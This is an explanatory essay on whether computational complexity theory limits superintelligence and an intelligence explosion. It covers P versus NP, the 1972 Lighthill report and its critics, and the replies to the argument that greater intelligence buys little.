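# Does computational complexity limit superintelligence? The objections and the replies

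## What complexity theory measures and what an intelligence explosion would be

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem, such as time and memory, grow as the problem gets bigger. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems design better AI systems, those design better ones still, and machine capability quickly pulls far ahead of human capability. Critics of the idea argue that many of the problems a very capable mind would want to solve get harder so quickly as they grow that greater intelligence would help little. They conclude that an intelligence explosion either cannot happen or would not matter much.

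### Cost as a function of size

The usual example is the travelling salesman problem. A salesman has a list of cities and the distance between each pair, and wants the shortest round trip that visits every city once. One such list, with its distances, is an *instance* of the problem. The size of an instance, *n*, is the length of its description. For this problem, the number of cities is a good enough measure.

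The obvious method is to check every tour and keep the shortest. From a fixed starting city, the other n − 1 cities can be visited in (n − 1)! orders, which makes (n − 1)!/2 different tours, because each loop can be travelled in two directions. Ten cities give 181,440 tours. Twenty give about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a machine that checked a billion tours a second would need almost two years to check them all. With twenty-five cities, it would need about ten million years.

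Complexity theorists describe an algorithm by its running time, the number of basic steps it takes as a function of the instance size n. Instances of the same size can differ in difficulty, so by convention the running time at size n is the time taken on the hardest one. Theorists then simplify this function with big-O notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the standard definition: a function g(n) is O(f(n)) if there are a fixed number c and a size n₀ such that g(n) < c·f(n) for every n from n₀ upwards. So n, 3n² and 50n² + 1000 are all O(n²). The function n³/1000 is not, even though it is smaller than n² for every n below 1,000, because it exceeds c·n² once n passes 1,000c, whatever the value of c. Big-O notation therefore ignores constant multipliers and everything that happens below n₀. It describes only *asymptotic* growth, which is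 how running time increases as instances become arbitrarily large.

The great divide is between polynomial growth (n, n², n³ and so on) and exponential growth (such as 2ⁿ). Here is how long a machine doing a billion steps a second would take:

| Steps needed | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 0.4 microseconds | 2.5 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| n³ | 8 microseconds | 125 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
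| 2ⁿ | 1 millisecond | 13 days | 4 × 10¹³ years |

At n = 20, nobody would notice the difference between the exponential algorithm and the cubic one. At n = 100, the exponential algorithm needs nearly three thousand times the present age of the universe, while the cubic one finishes in a millisecond. Adding one to n doubles the exponential algorithm's running time.

Complexity theorists draw the line between efficient and inefficient algorithms at polynomial time. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, raises the objection that an algorithm taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial and one taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, yet the exponential one would be much faster in practice. (At n = 100 it needs about one step, against 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the polynomial.) Some growth rates also fall between polynomial and exponential. He defends the line partly on theoretical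 grounds, because it stays in the same place under almost any choice of machine or way of writing down the input, and because a polynomial algorithm that calls another polynomial algorithm is still polynomial. He also appeals to experience, since polynomial algorithms have mostly turned out to be usable and exponential ones mostly not. The exceptions to this pattern matter a good deal in arguments about AI.

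An algorithm's running time is distinct from a problem's complexity, which is the running time of the best algorithm that could exist for the problem, whether or not anyone has found it. Testing whether a number is prime by dividing it by every smaller number takes time exponential in the number of digits, which is the size of the instance. Mathematicians worked on primality testing long before there were computers, but Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena didn't publish a polynomial-time test until 2004. The problem was easy in the theorists' sense even before anyone found the test. Breaking a number into its prime factors looks harder. The running time of the best known method grows faster than any polynomial, and there are numbers of around 400 decimal digits that nobody can factor with present equipment. Much of the cryptography on the internet depends on factoring remaining hard, though no one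 has proved that a fast method doesn't exist.

### P, NP and NP-hardness

A complexity class is a set of problems that can be solved within a given limit on resources such as time or memory. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard the solution is to find. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time". People often think it stands for "non-polynomial", but every problem in P is also in NP.

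Theorists usually state such problems as yes-or-no questions. The salesman's problem becomes "Is there a tour no longer than some limit b?" A short enough tour proves the answer is yes, and it is quick to check because this only requires adding up n distances. Karp's *P Versus NP*, a short essay for general readers, compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where it is hard to tell whether the pieces fit together but easy to inspect a finished picture.

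In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that any problem in NP can be efficiently translated into a single one, *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Leonid Levin proved a similar result in the Soviet Union around the same time. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. In 1972 Karp used chains of such translations, called reductions, to link 21 well-known problems, and researchers have since extended the list to thousands.

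A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. An NP-hard problem is *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. The yes-or-no version of the travelling salesman problem is NP-complete. The version that asks for the shortest tour is NP-hard but not obviously in NP, because there is no known quick way to confirm that a given tour is the shortest.

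Two larger classes sometimes come up. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time, such as deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board.

If P and NP were the same class, every problem whose answers can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. Hardly any complexity theorist expects this. Karp calls P ≠ NP the prevailing but "not quite universal" opinion, and Aaronson writes that essentially all of his colleagues work on the assumption that it is true. But it remains unproven, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize to whoever settles the question. (Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, so some problems certainly cannot be solved in polynomial time.) The claim that the travelling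 salesman problem "takes exponential time" is therefore either a well-supported conjecture about the problem or a fact about a particular algorithm.

Karp also writes that most combinatorial problems arising in practice are NP-complete and so very likely hard. The case against superintelligence builds on this claim. Scheduling, routing, circuit design and finding proofs all have NP-complete versions, and a superhuman planner would presumably work mostly on problems of this kind.

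### What a complexity class leaves out

NP-hardness concerns only a problem's hardest instances as the input size n grows without limit, but people can easily read more into it.

A problem's complexity class leaves out constant factors, the difficulty of typical instances, and the value of an answer. If two machines run the same algorithm, one of them a million times faster than the other, big-O notation gives both the same running time. Because theorists define running time by the worst case, a problem can be NP-hard on account of instances that rarely come up, while the ones people care about yield to a *heuristic*, a method that often works well without any guarantee. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that disputes the critics' argument premise by premise, notes that complexity theory is not meant to describe utility or consequences. A delivery firm that shortens its routes by one per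 cent may gain almost nothing or may undercut every competitor, depending on the market, and the class of the routing problem is the same in both cases.

Theorists left these things out on purpose, to get results that hold for every computer and every instance, so the omissions are not a flaw in the theory. But someone who wants to conclude that a superintelligence would achieve little has to account for them.

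### Too costly and impossible

Complexity is also different from *computability*, the older theory that Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel developed in the 1930s. Computability theory is about whether any algorithm can solve a problem, given unlimited time and memory. Some problems have no such algorithm. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running. The travelling salesman problem is computable, because the list-every-tour method always finds the right answer given enough time.

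Aaronson illustrates the gap with a letter that Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Church and Turing had shown that no mechanical procedure can sort all mathematical statements into the provable and the unprovable. Gödel asked a narrower question, whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This is computable, because a machine can check all 2ⁿ strings of n binary symbols, but for n = 1,000 the search would not finish within the lifetime of the universe. Gödel wrote that if some method needed only about n or n² steps, machines could take over the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. His question is very nearly the P versus NP problem, which was formulated some fifteen years later, and he was already asking it in terms of whether machines can replace thought.

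An older family of arguments against AI rests on computability. The best known, by John Lucas and Roger Penrose, uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Aaronson gives a reason to doubt that computability is the obstacle. Suppose that no conversation between two people ever runs beyond 10²⁰ bits. Then a finite table could list every way a conversation could have gone so far and, next to each, what a given person would say next. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a machine that talks exactly like a person is computable. Any obstacle must therefore lie in the time or memory the computation needs. Aaronson adds that he sees no compelling evidence for that kind of obstacle either, and that nobody could hope to prove one with the mathematics now available. Still, resource limits are at least the right kind of obstacle to argue about, which gives the complexity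 critics a better starting point than Lucas and Penrose had.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes mostly from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century.

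Good's definition implies that the machine designs machines better than people do. The argument for an intelligence explosion also needs the machine to design something better than *itself*, by a worthwhile margin and in a reasonable time, which the definition does not imply. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that the argument implicitly relies on repetition: a first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each has to be better at AI research than the one before.

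Good (1962) had said more about the cost of these steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the earliest statements of the intelligence explosion. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a "small percentage increase in cost", the baby Newton and better. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. A complexity critic would dispute that the increase in cost would be small. Good considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he thought it unlikely. An editor of the volume was less sure and raised a version of the complexity objection in a bracketed note at the end, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable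 that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress on them.

*Superintelligence* has since replaced Good's word "ultraintelligent", and here it means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Ord uses the term broadly, for a system that rewrites its own files as well as one that builds a successor from scratch. He includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work, and cases where the gains soon dwindle, as they would if each generation gained only half as much as the last. An *intelligence explosion* is the special case in which the process produces rapidly accelerating growth in capability. Ord expects even this growth to end eventually, but how far above the starting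 point it would end is an open question.

An argument against an intelligence explosion may not rule out superintelligence, and either could be possible without giving a machine much power over anyone. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but argued against runaway growth, partly on grounds of computational complexity. He thought we might have to program most of the improvements "painfully ourselves" and still end up with superhuman machines.

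Critics make three arguments. The first is that more intelligence would help little, because the computation a problem requires grows so steeply with its size that a far more capable machine could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, and would gain only slightly from doing so. The second is that self-improvement would stall, because each advance in AI is so much harder to find than the last that even a smarter designer would make slower and slower progress. The third is that a superintelligence could not pull decisively ahead of weaker minds, because some tasks, such as predicting or outplaying an opponent, are intractable for every mind.

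## The combinatorial explosion charge, from the Lighthill report onward

Complexity first became a serious charge against AI in Britain in 1972, when it was aimed at the whole research field rather than the idea of an intelligence explosion. The Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of British university science, was getting more and more applications for AI grants, and Edinburgh University, one of the two main centres, wanted an expensive American computer. The SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics who specialised in fluid dynamics, to survey the field. Lighthill had never worked on AI, and the SRC wanted an outsider's view. Lighthill (1972) based his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, on two months of reading and conversation, and called it "highly personal". He thanked some fifty people, including I. J. Good. The SRC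 published the survey with four commentaries in what is now usually called the *Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973).

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at particular tasks such as reading print, translating or proving theorems. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system. He thought both had produced respectable results, though fewer than their researchers had hoped. The B in Category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". By a robot he meant any device or program that imitates a human ability without doing a useful job, so this category included chess programs as well as machines that stacked blocks. Work on robots was supposed to join automation and brain research into one subject. Lighthill judged that it had failed to do so, and he doubted "whether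 the whole concept of AI as an integrated field of research" was valid.

### What Lighthill meant by the explosion

Speaking "as a mathematician", Lighthill singled out one cause of the disappointment, which was that researchers had not understood the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He meant that the number of ways to group the items in a program's store of knowledge grows explosively as the store gets bigger. A hundred facts form only 4,950 pairs but about 10³⁰ subsets.

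Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, made the same point about search in the longest of the commentaries. If a program has n alternatives at each step and the goal is r steps away, there are nʳ paths to try. Ten alternatives and ten steps make ten billion paths, and a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. Lighthill described this effect when he wrote that the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

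He wrote that about theorem proving, his clearest case. Logicians had shown that every valid formula of first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematics, has a proof, so a program that lists all possible proofs must eventually reach the right one. In the 1950s and early 1960s this looked like a way to automate mathematics, but the lists turned out to be hopelessly long.

Lighthill brought the same charge against general problem-solving programs and against programs that learned to recognise spoken words. He thought speech recognition was workable only for a vocabulary about the size of the ten digits. He also applied the charge to the most admired program of the day, Terry Winograd's, which held typed conversations about coloured blocks on an imaginary table top. He praised Winograd's thesis at length, but wrote that a large computer was only just powerful enough for a slow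 conversation about blocks, and that the explosion would "violently" oppose any extension to a much wider subject.

The charge fits theorem proving better than speech recognition. Theorem provers of that period worked through combinations one at a time. Lighthill gave no counts for speech, and it isn't obvious that learning to understand new speakers is hard because there are too many combinations.

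Lighthill thought the successful programs worked because people had put a great deal of knowledge into them. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings and depended on detailed chemistry supplied by its designers. He called this kind of stored human knowledge "heuristic" and considered the reliance on it a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI.

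Lighthill used chess to test the optimists' forecasts. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, a prediction quoted at the start of Dean and Naibo's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024). Fourteen years after the prediction, Lighthill found that the best programs played at the level of English county club players and that masters beat them easily. The programs looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that weighted features of the position. Because people had designed the formula, Lighthill credited them with the intelligence and the machine with "speed, reliability and biddability". He added that researchers did not then consider learning programs applicable to chess.

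He refused to speculate beyond the year 2000. He reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect, by then, systems that could learn and could handle a large store of knowledge on any subject.

### The replies

Sutherland called the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against basic AI research. He wrote that AI workers had known about it for years, and that theirs would be a dull subject if computers could produce intelligent behaviour by running huge searches. John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of the field, made the same reply in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, published in 1974. He wrote that researchers had recognised the problem "from the beginning", and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some of them had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. Minsky and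 Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, which predates Lighthill's survey, supports his account. It included a section on why they were studying knowledge and learning rather than theorem proving or tree searching.

Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, listed several of these devices in his own commentary. One was alpha-beta pruning, which drops a line of play as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than an alternative the program has already examined. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means scoring 35⁸ positions, or about two trillion. With alpha-beta pruning, a program that happens to look at the best moves first gets the same answer after scoring about three million. The number still grows exponentially with depth, but by a factor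 of about six per move instead of 35, so the same computer can look twice as far ahead.

Lighthill also objected that a program that needed heuristics was using somebody else's intelligence. Sutherland replied that studying how to express and use such knowledge was scientifically worthwhile whoever supplied it, but he conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own heuristics. It was also too early to know how much heuristics could reduce the combinatorial explosion, and Sutherland called Lighthill's pessimism about this "almost an act of faith".

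Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, pointed out that researchers had found at least one general principle. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had proved that a search guided by estimates of the remaining distance to the goal will find the shortest route, provided the estimates are never too high. Needham doubted that there were many more such principles to find. The theorem also takes the estimates as given, and Lighthill complained that a human had to provide them.

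In 1973 the BBC filmed a debate on the survey at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, according to *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017), a page from Edinburgh's Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute. A programme note, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, described him as very pessimistic about using computers, "even the very largest", to give robots anything like human intelligence. McCarthy's notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), do not mention the combinatorial explosion by name. His main complaint was that Lighthill had ignored the study of intellectual mechanisms for their own sake, and he asked why anyone should declare the field a failure after only 25 years.

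McCarthy thought Lighthill had repeated a mistake of the first chess programmers. Experiments had shown that programs lost mostly because they examined the wrong lines of play, and rarely because they misjudged the position at the end of one. McCarthy expected master-level play to require programs that could recognise patterns and "chess ideas", not just better tree search. He bet £250 on progress by 1978, and lost when David Levy, the Scottish master who had taken the other side, beat the strongest program of the day.

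### The effect on British funding

The Royal Society archivist Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that money for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly" after the report. An overview published with the archived report describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and at the SRC that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came only after a review meeting in September 1982. Neither account gives the size of the cut.

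Lighthill's independence is disputed. The historian Jon Agar went through his correspondence and concludes in *What is science for?* (2020) that the SRC gave him some direction before he began. Agar also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. If that is right, Lighthill might well have recommended much the same thing without the combinatorial explosion argument.

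It is also hard to say how much of the damage the report caused. Bushell recounts that the Edinburgh department was already in trouble. Gregory had left in 1970, and those who stayed were quarrelling over administrative duties and access to computers. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the department's leading scientists, sided with Lighthill. Nilsson and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers in protest in May 1973, and Agar lists one other protest from the United States. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", because the university reorganised the work and Michie moved to the sidelines.

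### From an informal worry to theorems

Lighthill's survey contains no theorems about hardness, but mathematicians were proving some as he wrote. The field of computational complexity was young, and Cook (1983) credits a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns with naming it. Cook's result on satisfiability dates from 1971 and Karp's 21 linked problems from 1972. Cook presented his result as evidence that one kind of theorem proving is hard, namely recognising tautologies, the formulas of propositional logic that are true whatever values their variables take. But he had no *lower bound*, meaning a proof that every algorithm for this task needs at least a stated amount of time or memory.

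Complexity theory also shows a flaw in the informal version of the argument, because a huge number of combinations does not by itself make a problem hard. A hundred names have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, yet a computer can sort them alphabetically with fewer than 600 comparisons, since each comparison rules out a vast number of orders at once. If a problem is NP-hard, there is reason to think that no such shortcut works on every instance of it. But NP-hardness has to be established for each task, and counting the ways to group the items in a knowledge base does not establish it.

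In 1974, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any procedure for deciding the statements of certain mathematical theories must take at least exponential time (Lipton 2010, *Proving that proving is hard*). For the theory of real-number addition, the hardest statements of length n require at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is a fixed positive number. For whole-number addition, the bound is doubly exponential, 2^(2^(cn)). These results do not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption. Similar bounds apply to the length of proofs, so some true statements have no proof short enough for any person or machine to write out.

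Rabin took this message to AI researchers the same year in a conference paper, *Theoretical Impediments to Artificial Intelligence*. Church's and Turing's earlier results had left open the hope that theorem proving would be manageable in the parts of mathematics that have a decision procedure. Rabin argued that such a procedure can still be useless on some fairly short statements. His claim was far more exact than Lighthill's, but also narrower, because it concerned the hardest statements in particular formal theories.

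Dean and Naibo defend an updated version of the argument. They hold that settling open questions in mathematics will stay difficult for computers for essentially the same reason that it is difficult for people. They examine three open problems that computers had helped to resolve or advance by 2024, and classify all three results as refined brute-force search on statements of a logically simple form. Their judgement covers only those three results and does not show what later systems can do. Their conclusion is also compatible with machines being far better at mathematics than any human, because a task can be hard for everyone and still much less hard for some.

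### Lighthill's verdict in hindsight

Lighthill was right about the methods he saw. Blind search does not scale, and the theorems of the 1970s helped to explain why. He was also right that hand-written knowledge worked only in narrow subjects. Nobody turned Winograd's program into one that could talk about everything. In the 1980s companies built "expert systems" by turning specialists' knowledge into rules, much as DENDRAL's designers had done. These systems were expensive to extend and maintain.

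Lighthill went wrong in treating the limits of these methods as limits on machines. He knew that programs might learn, but he judged learning by what the computers of 1972 could do with it. By the 1990s, neural networks trained on examples were commercially reading handwritten characters on bank cheques, a task he had thought "completely out of reach". Today's language models can talk about almost any subject because they have learned from enormous amounts of text. His forecast for the twentieth century held up fairly well, since by 2000 nobody had built a general system of the kind he doubted. But his reasoning also applied to the years after 2000. If the combinatorial explosion cancels out every gain in computing power and only people can supply the knowledge to get round it, such a system should have been as remote in 2020 as in 1972.

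Roughly speaking, more computing power and better search methods overturned Lighthill's verdict on how well machines could play chess. In 1983 the chess machine Belle reached master level mainly by searching very fast on purpose-built hardware, without the "chess ideas" that McCarthy had thought necessary. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions a second. But engineers and grandmasters had written most of Deep Blue's evaluation function, so Lighthill could still have said that the intelligence was human.

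Learned evaluation removed that defence. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules and trained a neural network on games against itself. The network scored positions and suggested which moves to examine, so it covered both Lighthill's evaluation function and McCarthy's choice of lines. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. But DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips to generate the training games. Stockfish provided a cleaner comparison in 2020, when its developers replaced much of its handwritten formula for judging positions with a small learned network, and the program became clearly stronger on ordinary computers.

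None of these programs searches every possible chess game, and there are as many possible games now as in 1972. To win, the programs only had to choose better moves than their opponents.

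## The argument that more intelligence buys little

Critics who turn complexity theory against superintelligence today mostly accept that machines may come to match or surpass people. They doubt that this would change as much as others expect. The writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks they are wrong, reconstructed their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. His eight steps reduce to five premises:

1. The important tasks are NP-hard or worse.
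2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only slight long-term effects.

If all five premises are true, even the most capable AI system would change little in the long run. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows, but he considers every premise questionable or false. His longer version of the argument also assumes that if each AI system has a small effect, their combined effect is small too. That is doubtful for software, since anyone with enough hardware can run a million copies.

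Researchers keep identifying more computationally hard tasks. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) cites a proof by Arle and Carlson that medical diagnosis and treatment is NP-complete. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) cites a proof by Wojtowicz that persuasion is too, since finding a convincing argument is hard but checking one is easy. Yet doctors diagnose patients and lawyers persuade juries every day, so people can be skilled at a task even if it is NP-complete.

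### The critics' versions

None of the critics states all five premises. Branwen filled in the gaps, and each critic uses the argument for a different purpose.

Branwen mainly argues against *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a 2014 guest post by Ramez Naam on the blog of his fellow science-fiction writer Charles Stross. Naam argued that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". His example was chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but the exact equations for atoms and molecules are still intractable for more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, and even the fastest and least accurate of these take time proportional to the square of the system's size. Naam applied this reasoning to the design of AI systems, mainly to argue against a sudden takeoff. He thought human-level minds in software were possible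 and would be "a big deal".

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, wrote about jobs in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*. He observed that NASA now employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it had human calculators in the 1960s. More computing power had opened up new classes of problems, but only because people found efficient ways to program the calculations. Since some problems will always be hard for computers, he concluded, people who can push that boundary forward need not fear a lack of work, "at least for now". But unless brains can do something that computers cannot, a problem that is hard for every algorithm is also hard for people, so its hardness is no reason to expect that people will keep the job of working on it. Branwen also points out that chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of machine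 success, are computationally hard.

Myhrvold later gave a different reason for doubt. Cosmic Log's *Prediction* (2025) reports that he expected AI to reach human level but thought this would take "at least one miracle", because machines could not yet create a new abstract concept and reason about it.

Walsh comes closest to a pure complexity argument. He writes that even exponential improvements in performance cannot overcome computational complexity, because some algorithms take more than exponential time. He acknowledges the usual objections, that much of the theory concerns worst cases and that AI researchers rely on heuristics. But he holds that heuristics also have fundamental limits, so there will be classes of problems that a superhuman intelligence cannot solve well, "even approximately". Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a machine can be superintelligent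 without solving every problem, and that many problems at every level of difficulty are solvable. Walsh could agree, since he expected superhuman AI.

Keith Adams (2026) makes the broadest claim. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that hard problems limit every mind, natural or artificial, and that "the intractability results don't care how smart they are". He offers this as a reason against extreme measures to prevent AI catastrophe, though he admits that he has no exact mapping from hardness to AI safety. He also doesn't estimate how much better a smarter system would do on hard problems than a less smart one.

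Few people dispute that a superintelligence would have limits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses superintelligence as a serious prospect, lists complexity theory among the known limits on it, along with physical limits such as the speed of light. It describes a superintelligence as "neither all-knowing nor all-powerful".

Some arguments that more intelligence adds little do not rely on computational hardness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as theorem proving, coding and chess, but sees the difficulty in open-ended situations where data are missing. It argues that no system could predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has reliable moment-to-moment data on people's feelings and circumstances. This differs from the complexity critics' argument,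 since theorem proving and chess are among the tasks for which theorists have proved hardness results.

### What a larger budget buys

The claim that the best agent gets only slightly ahead depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Suppose two agents run the same algorithm, but the second can run a million times as many steps as the first. If the algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, each doubling of the available steps adds one to the largest size an agent can solve. A million is about 2²⁰, so if the first agent can solve problems up to size 50, the second can solve them up to about size 70. If the algorithm takes n³ steps, the largest solvable size grows with the cube root of the available steps. The cube root of a million is 100, so the second agent can solve problems up to size 5,000.

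Here is the gain in solvable size for three increases in budget:

| Steps needed | 1,000 times the budget | 1 million times | 1 trillion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | size × 32 | size × 1,000 | size × 1 million |
| n³ | size × 10 | size × 100 | size × 10,000 |
| 1.1ⁿ | size + 72 | size + 145 | size + 290 |
| 2ⁿ | size + 10 | size + 20 | size + 40 |

Extra computation helps even less with Walsh's super-exponential algorithms. If an algorithm takes n! steps and an agent can manage n = 20, an agent that can run a million times as many steps can manage only n = 24.

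The critics are therefore right about algorithms that take 2ⁿ steps. But as the table shows, Naam is wrong to treat every running time that grows faster than linearly as the same kind of obstacle. With a trillion times more computing power, a chemist using one of Naam's quadratic approximations could model a system a million times larger, while an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps could only increase n by about 40.

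The base of the exponential matters too. The same increase in computing power adds about seven times as much to the solvable problem size when running time grows as 1.1ⁿ as when it grows as 2ⁿ. A better algorithm can lower the base, as alpha-beta pruning did for chess, from 35 to about six at best. With a million times the computing power, a program without pruning can look about four moves further ahead, and a program with the best possible pruning nearly eight. In his reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy quotes his own earlier view that some classes of problems will always be only approximately solvable, and that better solutions will come from extra hardware and not from higher intelligence. Pruning is a difficulty for this view because it improved the search without any new hardware.

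### Small leads and large rewards

Even where the critics are right about how large a problem can be solved, they have to show that a slightly better answer is only slightly more useful. Chess is a poor example for them. If each extra move of look-ahead takes six times as much computation, a program that runs a thousand times faster gains less than four moves. Yet the chess machine Belle reached master level mainly through speed, because even a few extra moves are valuable when the opponent cannot see them.

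In many contests, the reward depends on who is ahead and very little on the size of the lead. A sprinter who wins by a hundredth of a second still gets the gold medal. If two companies are looking for the same drug, the one that files for a patent a day earlier may get the entire market. Suppose a prize goes to whoever solves the largest instance of some problem. An agent that reaches size 51 wins the whole prize over one that reaches 50, just as it would if it had reached 5,000.

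Other rewards grow in proportion to the quality of the answer, as the premise requires. A household that finds a one per cent shorter route for its errands saves about one per cent of its fuel. In some tasks, more computing power brings no benefit. An attacker who breaks a cipher by trying every key of n bits needs up to 2ⁿ trials. If one attacker can break 80-bit keys this way, another with a million times the computing power can break 100-bit keys, but neither can break 128-bit keys. Adams has this kind of case in mind when he uses cryptography as a model.

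The premise is therefore true of only some tasks. It is least plausible where agents compete directly, as in financial markets, war and races to make a scientific discovery first.

Branwen supports his case with animal brains. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. He suggests that each added neuron brought less than the one before, since a cat hardly seems eleven times as clever as a mouse. Yet humans, with 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have remade the planet and gone to the moon. The comparison shows that a species can change the world even if returns to brain size diminish. It is weaker evidence that small differences in intelligence have large effects, because nobody has measured how much more intelligent humans are than cats. Much of what humans have achieved also depends on methods that people inherited from earlier generations and could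 not have invented alone.

### Small edges over many decisions

The last premise is that slightly greater rewards have slight effects in the long run, but small advantages can accumulate. Suppose two agents meet in a series of contests with equal stakes, and the better one has a 51 per cent chance of winning each. Its chance of being ahead is 54 per cent after 100 contests, about 73 per cent after 1,000 and about 98 per cent after 10,000.

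The better agent pulls ahead over many contests because its expected lead grows faster than the typical swing due to luck. On average, it gains two more wins than losses in every 100 contests, so its expected lead after *n* contests is 0.02*n*. The typical swing, measured by the standard deviation of the lead, is about √*n*. After 1,000 contests, the expected lead is 20 and the typical swing is about 32, so luck can easily hide the difference. After 10,000 contests, the expected lead is 200 and the typical swing is about 100.

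Branwen's own example starts from a much larger edge. Under the standard chess rating formula, the best program of 2016 had an expected score of 94 per cent per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Treating that score as the chance of winning and ignoring draws, Branwen calculates that the program would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. He also points to compound interest. If two investors start with the same capital and one's grows by one per cent more each year, it will be twice as large as the other's after 70 years.

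The 51 per cent example assumes that the contests are independent, that the stakes are equal, that the edge stays the same and that no single loss puts an agent out of the game. Real decisions often break these assumptions:

- A trader who makes 10,000 trades on one theory of the market has not made 10,000 independent bets. If the trades come in blocks of 100 that all win or all lose together, there are really only 100 contests, and the chance of being ahead falls from 98 per cent to 54.
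- One decision may outweigh all the others, such as whether to start a war. A 51 per cent chance of getting it right is then worth little more than 50.
- Rivals can copy whatever gives the better agent its edge, and the edge then shrinks before it has had time to add up.
- An agent that stakes everything on every contest has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving ten of them, even with its edge.

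The reply from accumulation therefore works well for agents that make very many separate decisions and can survive a loss on any one of them, as a trading firm or a large fleet of AI systems might. But it is weak when an agent takes a rare gamble with everything at stake.

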